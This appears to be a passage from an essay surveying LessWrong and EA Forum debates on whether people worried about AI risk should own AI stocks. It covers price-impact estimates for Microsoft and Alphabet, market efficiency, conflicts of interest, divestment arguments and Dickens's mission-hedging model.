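Alphabet is a harder test today because of its recent share sale and the $85 billion or more it borrowed in a year. Companies usually lock in a bond's interest rate when they sell it, so a lower share price that month can raise their interest payments for the life of the bond. If Alphabet's new loans last ten years on average, a year of borrowing commits it to as much interest as borrowing $850 billion for one year. For Microsoft, whose debt was steady, the commenter used total debt as the equivalent figure. The table also spreads Alphabet's share sale (about $50 billion, excluding the part for staff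 taxes) evenly over a year and leaves out buybacks.

| | Microsoft, 2023 | Alphabet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investor sells | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Share price falls by | 1 cent for a month | 1 cent for a month |
| Borrowing affected, per year | $60 billion | $850 billion |
| Extra interest | $5,000 | $71,000 |
| Lost on new shares | Ignored | $118,000 |
| Total cost to the company | $5,000 | $189,000 |
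| Cut in AI spending | $500 | Up to $189,000 |

The Alphabet result, 63 cents for each dollar sold, is uncomfortably close to the upper limit, mostly because of the assumption that the sale lowers the share price by one cent. Alphabet has roughly 12 billion shares, so a one-cent fall takes $120 million off its market value, 400 times what the investor sold. If each dollar sold instead lowered Alphabet's market value by $5, the estimate for the whole market and probably too high for one company, the price would fall by about an eightieth of a cent. Alphabet would lose about $2,400 if that lasted a month, or $14,000 if it lasted six. The six-month loss is a little under 5 cents per dollar sold, or about one part in 14 million of the company's capital spending plan for the year.

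The same correction lowers the original Microsoft estimate from $500 to about $10. AI companies are more sensitive to their share prices than they were in 2023, but the commenter's guess about the price was so generous that $500 still looks high for Microsoft.

### Betting that the market is wrong

Investors who buy AI stocks to profit from AGI usually think the market has underestimated it. Many of them also say that their purchases have no effect, because informed investors keep prices correct. These two claims seem at first to conflict.

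In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, for signs that markets expected transformative AI. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, economists' version of price efficiency. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, and less saving should raise interest rates. In one simple calculation, the real rate is 1% plus the rate of economic growth, so growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and certainty of 30% growth gives 31%. The US 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

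Either investors were right not to expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years, or they had made an enormous mistake. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong, at least $1 trillion could be made in US government bonds alone. They presented the low interest rates as evidence about when AI would arrive, but forum users who buy AI stocks often prefer to think that investors were wrong.

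Bonds could be mispriced without Nvidia being too cheap. Chow and colleagues warned that share prices are a poor guide to expectations about AI, partly because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. Successful AI could therefore push share prices down by raising interest rates. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* replied that chipmakers would probably do better than the average company if investors came to expect very rapid growth. Buying Nvidia because bonds look mispriced makes sense only if something like that is true.

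The two claims are compatible. Suppose Halden is really worth $20 a share but trades at $10 because the large funds are convinced that is all it is worth. An enthusiast who buys at $10 hardly moves the price, because the funds are happy to sell. When the funds change their minds, the price rises to $20 whether or not the enthusiast bought any shares. The purchase has little effect as long as the funds are rich and confident, so Hillebrandt's condition that markets be efficient is stronger than necessary. But an investor can't consistently claim both that the funds know what Halden is worth and that buying Halden will beat the market.

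An investor who knows better has one way to move the price, which is to convince the funds. An anonymous order for 1,000 shares won't do that, but a famous investor's large purchase might, and so might a persuasive essay by someone who owns no shares.

Being right also gives investors more money to trade with. An EA Forum commenter argued that a minority can be right about AGI and still not have made enough money to correct the price. Someone who put $30,000 into Nvidia when *Investing for a world transformed by AI* appeared would have had about $300,000 in November 2024. Their share of Nvidia would not have grown. But if they moved the money into a smaller AI company whose price had not risen, they could buy ten times as much of it as the original $30,000 would have bought.

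## Conflicts of interest, complicity and how opinion moved

Some forum users would object to buying a few Nvidia shares even if it had no measurable effect on Nvidia. The shares may bias people who are supposed to be warning others about AI. Profiting from a danger may be wrong, even for someone who doesn't add to it. And people who think alike may all make the same choice, so that effects too small to notice in one account add up across thousands.

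### Bias

By the time of the 2023 dialogue on making money from AGI, Habryka had been trying to persuade friends at AI companies to get rid of their company shares. Habryka thought large stakes made it hard to think clearly, though less so than the companies' social environment did. Putting a huge fraction of one's savings into Google or Nvidia would probably have a similar effect, Habryka thought, but a weaker one if the holdings were more spread out. Many people Habryka knew were campaigning for government action that could seriously hurt their own returns.

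An adviser with $200,000 in savings might have to tell a government whether to pause the training of large AI models. If a pause would halve Nvidia's share price, the adviser would lose $50,000 with half the savings in Nvidia, but only $5,000 with a twentieth.

Mowshowitz wasn't worried about his own incentives, because his AI stocks were "at best a small hedge" of his real exposure to AI and wouldn't change anything, but he saw a possible problem for someone with a lot of private OpenAI stock. His reply works well against the fear that investors will knowingly trade safety for money, since no sum is worth dying for, but less well against the risk that they will deceive themselves. An adviser who owns AI stock would personally lose money as soon as a pause began, while the benefit of the pause is uncertain and shared with everyone, so the adviser might find the arguments against a pause more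 convincing than they are.

Safety researchers at AI companies often have the most to lose financially. Habryka had considered setting up a fund to buy their private shares, so that they could blow the whistle or call for a halt without ruining their finances. One obstacle was that companies often forbid employees to hedge their shares. Mowshowitz preferred to avoid private AI shares until he knew more about whose incentives a purchase would change and how much it would raise the price. The fund's backers would take on the conflict of interest along with the shares, so they would need to be people with little influence over AI safety.

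Some organisations have rules about their staff's financial conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, barred its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but its rules on personal investments did not cover index funds. A ban on trading also doesn't remove the bias from shares that someone already owns. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has a stricter rule for a narrower group. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, it takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under test.

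### "Divest!"

The longest argument about bias followed a warning to AI safety groups about their funding. In *AI stocks could crash. And this could have implications for AI safety*, Todd (2024) pointed out that the fortunes of many of the groups' donors rose and fell with AI stocks. The foundation Good Ventures still seemed to own Meta shares, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Todd had put about half of his stock market investments into AI companies.

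A commenter replied "Divest!" and called this an unpopular opinion in effective altruism. The commenter compared AI safety donors who own AI companies to climate donors who own oil companies, and imagined the excuses they might make. One imagined donor expects AGI in the 2030s because the shares will have made them rich by then. Another would support a pause, but wants to sell some Anthropic stock at ten times the price first.

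Another user suggested keeping the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity. This would remove the temptation to get rich, but the critic answered that donors would also love to be able to give away a billion dollars, so they would still be biased towards the companies and against stopping AGI altogether.

The same user asked how the harm from the conflict of interest compared with the benefit of the extra donations, given that Nvidia's shares had tripled in a year. They also asked whether the critic would give up S&P 500 funds, since seven big technology companies made up around 30% of the index. The critic thought that would be going too far, because holding an index fund is a neutral position on AI. The user disagreed, arguing that someone who wanted to be neutral would avoid AI companies or even bet against them slightly, to offset what they would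 gain from AI making the whole economy more productive.

The critic also asked why climate campaigners weren't buying into new oil drilling. The user replied that oil offered limited profits, and that they would invest if someone gave them decent arguments for unusually high returns. The user therefore accepted the comparison with oil but denied that investing in oil would be wrong.

Todd shared the worry about bias and credibility, but thought that avoiding AI stocks could cost too much. If AI transforms the economy, AI companies might grow from 5% of the stock index to more than 50%. Suppose that they reach 50% while the whole index doubles in value. The results for $100 depend heavily on which companies count as AI companies at the start:

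| AI companies' share of the index at the start | $100 in AI stocks | $100 in the index | $100 in everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Todd's figure) | $2,000 | $200 | $105 |
| 30% (all seven big technology companies) | $333 | $200 | $143 |

In the first row, the donor who avoids AI stocks ends up with about a twentieth as much as the donor who buys only AI stocks, as Todd said. In the second row, the fraction is a little under half. Both rows assume that the growth comes from companies already in the index. If new AI companies go public and join the index, AI's share of it will rise without making today's shareholders any richer.

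The critic also expected AI stocks to do well, but thought the biggest gains might come only months before a catastrophe, too late for donors to use them. Todd replied that much of the money's value might come from what donors could do with it after AI had gone well, unless catastrophe was very likely, as the critic believed.

### How much more would donors have to give?

In 2022, Michael Dickens used a mathematical model of mission hedging to compare two investments for a donor who sells a little of a "legacy asset", such as shares in one company that made the donor rich. The donor can buy either the portfolio with the best expected return for its risk or a hedge that follows AI progress, such as a basket of AI stocks.

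Dickens expected AI stocks to return 7% a year, with volatility (the typical size of yearly swings) of 25%. A portfolio of the world's shares and bonds would return only 5%, but its volatility would be 9%, low enough for an investor to borrow and invest more. With borrowed money and a larger proportion of shares, the diversified portfolio would return about 12% with volatility of 30%. AI stocks held as a hedge would therefore return about five percentage points a year less, and to make up for that they would have to pay off when donations do the most good.

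Whether AI stocks can work as a hedge depends on how unpredictable AI progress is and how closely the stocks follow it. Dickens estimated the volatility of AI progress at between 4% and 20%, using company revenues, scores on AI tests and forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Dickens put the correlation between the hedge and AI progress at about 0.2 for a simple basket of stocks and at most 0.5 for a carefully chosen one, where 1 would mean they moved together perfectly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Semiconductor shares had followed AI test scores barely more closely than the S&P 500 had.

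| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation the hedge needs to win |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible figure is high enough |

These figures assume that a donation becomes more valuable in proportion to AI progress. In another version, where wealth simply grows until AGI arrives, hedging lost under every reasonable set of assumptions. Even on optimistic estimates, it also lost to a more aggressive diversified portfolio that favoured cheap shares and shares whose prices had been rising.

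Donors who can't borrow should probably hedge after all, because they can't turn the diversified portfolio's lower risk into a higher return. Many charities may be unable to borrow. The borrowing in Dickens's model is also risky, because a diversified portfolio with 30% volatility would have lost about 70% of its value in the 2008 recession.

The answer can also change if AI stocks beat the market. Even with AI progress at 10% volatility and a correlation of only 0.2, AI stocks would need just one extra percentage point of return a year to beat the ordinary diversified portfolio, and ten to beat the aggressive one. Dickens called this ordinary profit-seeking, and gave a 60% chance that AI safety donors should not hold extra AI stocks for any reason. The model did not include the effect of purchases on AI companies or the bias that worried Habryka, both of which would count further against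 AI stocks.

AI stocks then beat the market by a wide margin. In the 2023 dialogue, Kreutter had suggested starting with TSMC, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, ASML and Nvidia. About a year later, a LessWrong user calculated that buying all six in proportion to their size would have earned about 60% a year. Returns depended on which AI stocks people bought, though. An AI index fund mentioned in the same dialogue returned only 12% in 2024.

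A former hedge fund employee objected that a high return can simply be a reward for taking more risk. The fairer comparison was with an S&P 500 fund bought with enough borrowed money to make it equally volatile. The six stocks still looked good by that standard. Their Sharpe ratio (the return above the interest on cash, divided by volatility) was 2, the minimum the commenter's old firm had looked for in a trade. But the return came from one very good year for AI companies, and the input to Dickens's model should be the return a donor could reasonably have expected beforehand.

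Extra money is also worth more to safety groups at some times than at others. In *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, a user proposed asking whether safety groups or big technology companies would be shorter of cash when it mattered most. The user suggested that donors should buy technology stocks if it was the safety groups, and perhaps sell them, even at a loss, if it was the companies. The user leaned towards thinking that investing was "not so bad", but that view is harder to defend now that several of the companies are spending more cash than they bring in.

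### Profiting from a danger

Another user in the same thread thought it "altruistically very bad" to invest in companies because one expects them to profit from an action that might end the world, and didn't see why the question was on the EA Forum. The user who asked the question thought the objection worth discussing, but downvoted the comment for suggesting that the post didn't belong there. Others replied that buying shares from another investor doesn't help the company. That is a good answer to the claim that buyers cause harm, but it doesn't address the objection to profiting from that harm.

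A commenter on *Ethical AI investments?* argued that buying a computer probably helps Nvidia far more than holding its shares does, so someone who cares only about consequences has little reason to sell. But the commenter agreed that choosing to profit from actions that might destroy humanity seemed wrong in a way that adding up consequences doesn't capture.

Somebody else in the thread compared buying the shares because one investor makes no difference to voting for Hitler because one vote makes no difference. The person who made the Microsoft estimate replied that such a voter gains nothing, whereas an investor gets money that can do more good than the purchase does harm. They still supported selling for anyone who felt terrible about owning Nvidia.

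This objection has no obvious limit. Pension funds own Nvidia shares, and most people with savings benefit when large companies do well. The EA Forum user's wording suggests one possible limit, since the user condemned investing in a company *because* it would profit from the danger. That applies to someone who buys extra Nvidia shares as a bet on AGI, but not to someone with an ordinary index fund.

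Investing can also look like approval. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans or getting involved in work that Dai thought increased the danger. Dai also wanted to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favour. A small investor who buys Alphabet shares through a broker doesn't signal approval unless they tell people about it.

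In a 2026 thread, a LessWrong user extended this complaint to promoting AI products. One target was a contest for fiction written with AI, whose finalists are listed in the *'Unslop AI fiction contest' directory*. The user compared people who warn about AI and then promote such contests to climate activists running a competition for the best steak cooked over coal.

### People who think alike

The user who considered buying Microsoft and Alphabet stock in 2020 reasoned that one small investor's choice represented the choices of many. This resembles functional decision theory, an idea popular on LessWrong, which tells people to choose as if they were setting a policy for everyone whose reasoning matches theirs. Jaan Tallinn, who helped fund Anthropic's first investment round, had a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He later accepted that critics could reasonably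 object to this policy on the basis of functional decision theory, though Anthropic's founders would have had no trouble raising the money elsewhere.

Dai replied that he did not endorse using the theory this way, because people differ in their appetite for risk, their ethics and their views on AI, so the group whose decisions match one person's might be tiny. Another user argued that someone who cooperates because of functional decision theory can influence only people who also follow it, since everyone else would have made the same choice anyway.

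If thousands of people act alike, their profits grow along with the harm. Suppose 10,000 people each buy $10,000 of Alphabet shares, and each dollar adds five cents to AI spending, roughly the high estimate for Alphabet. Together they add $5 million to AI spending. If the shares beat an index fund by ten percentage points that year and the buyers donate half of the difference, they give $5 million to AI safety. For one buyer, both figures are $500. Acting together makes the decision more important, but it doesn't change whether buying is better than selling.

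If most AI safety donors own the same stocks, a crash will hit all of them at once, and safety groups will have trouble replacing one donor with another. That was Todd's original concern, and it holds even if buying the stocks has no effect on the companies.

The user who complained about the fiction contest tried to estimate the harm done by each person's contribution to AI development. If AI has a one in eight chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is a billion deaths. Total investment in AI was under $2 trillion, so the user reasoned that contributing $2,000 was about as bad as killing a stranger. If each dollar spent on Alphabet shares adds five cents to AI development, it would take $40,000 of shares to add $2,000.

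This calculation spreads the danger evenly over every dollar, as if cutting spending by 1% would make extinction 1% less likely. If that cut only delayed AI by a few days, the last dollar would do much less harm than the average one. Another user replied that AI companies would respond to new investment partly by raising less from other people. The first user thought that investment attracts more investment, but explained that the estimate was about money that reaches AI companies, for example when people buy their products, and that buying existing shares on the stock market had "minimal direct impact".

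### How opinion moved

In early 2023, the user who started *Ethical AI investments?* had "a bit of a freak out" after watching Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast and sold four technology stocks. One commenter replied that six to twelve months earlier they had cursed at someone on LessWrong for asking whether to invest in Google, but that their feelings were now "a little more mixed". They thought that if any AI investments were ethically safe, they were probably those in the largest companies, which had plenty of cash. This commenter's shift towards accepting AI stocks is the clearest change of mind in any of the threads.

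LessWrong users can vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. The Microsoft estimate in that thread scored fairly well as worth reading and clearly negative on agreement, but nobody had explained why they disagreed. Its author thought one user with a heavily weighted vote had caused most of the negative score. If so, the agreement score is poor evidence of what most readers thought.

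Opinion on the EA Forum was also divided in 2023. One user had asked twice before why people would invest in companies they thought harmful, and hadn't received a good answer. By November, the participants in the LessWrong dialogue mostly agreed that ordinary investors could buy shares in the big technology companies with a clear conscience. In May 2024, the critic who told donors to divest expected to be in the minority. Todd's post warning of a crash received 173 points, but that score doesn't measure support for selling.

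*Should I Divest from AI*, a 2025 LessWrong question, suggested that investors could give their profits to AI safety charities. A commenter replied that technical safety research had probably made matters slightly worse, because people building more powerful AI could use the results. The author concluded that people should push harder for divestment, since the profits would have no good use. The commenter then clarified that donations for lobbying or public warnings could still help.

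*Investing in light of AI risk* (2026) accepts that one person's purchases make almost no difference, but its author had stayed out of Nvidia and liked knowing that their own purchases pushed in the right direction. Most of the post is about what to buy instead. It suggests funds that hold small or European companies, which have less money in AI, and hoarding metals such as gallium and germanium, which might make data centres more expensive. Mines produce these metals as by-products of other metals, so they can't easily increase the supply when the price rises. The post also considers bitcoin, which competes with AI for electricity and hardware, but warns that the extra demand might eventually help hardware companies expand.

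The 2026 thread about promoting AI began with much the same question that the EA Forum user had asked twice by 2023. Its author still hadn't heard a satisfactory explanation of why prominent people who warn about AI also invest in it. Several commenters replied that divestment was too small to matter. One added that a safety-minded investor might use the profits to buy computing power just before AI began improving very quickly. The same commenter said the best reason not to invest was the risk of secretly hoping one's shares would rise.

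There seems to be no survey of how many forum users own AI stocks or think others should avoid them. Any claim of consensus is based on a few threads, each with its own small group of commenters, some of whom owned the stocks they were discussing.
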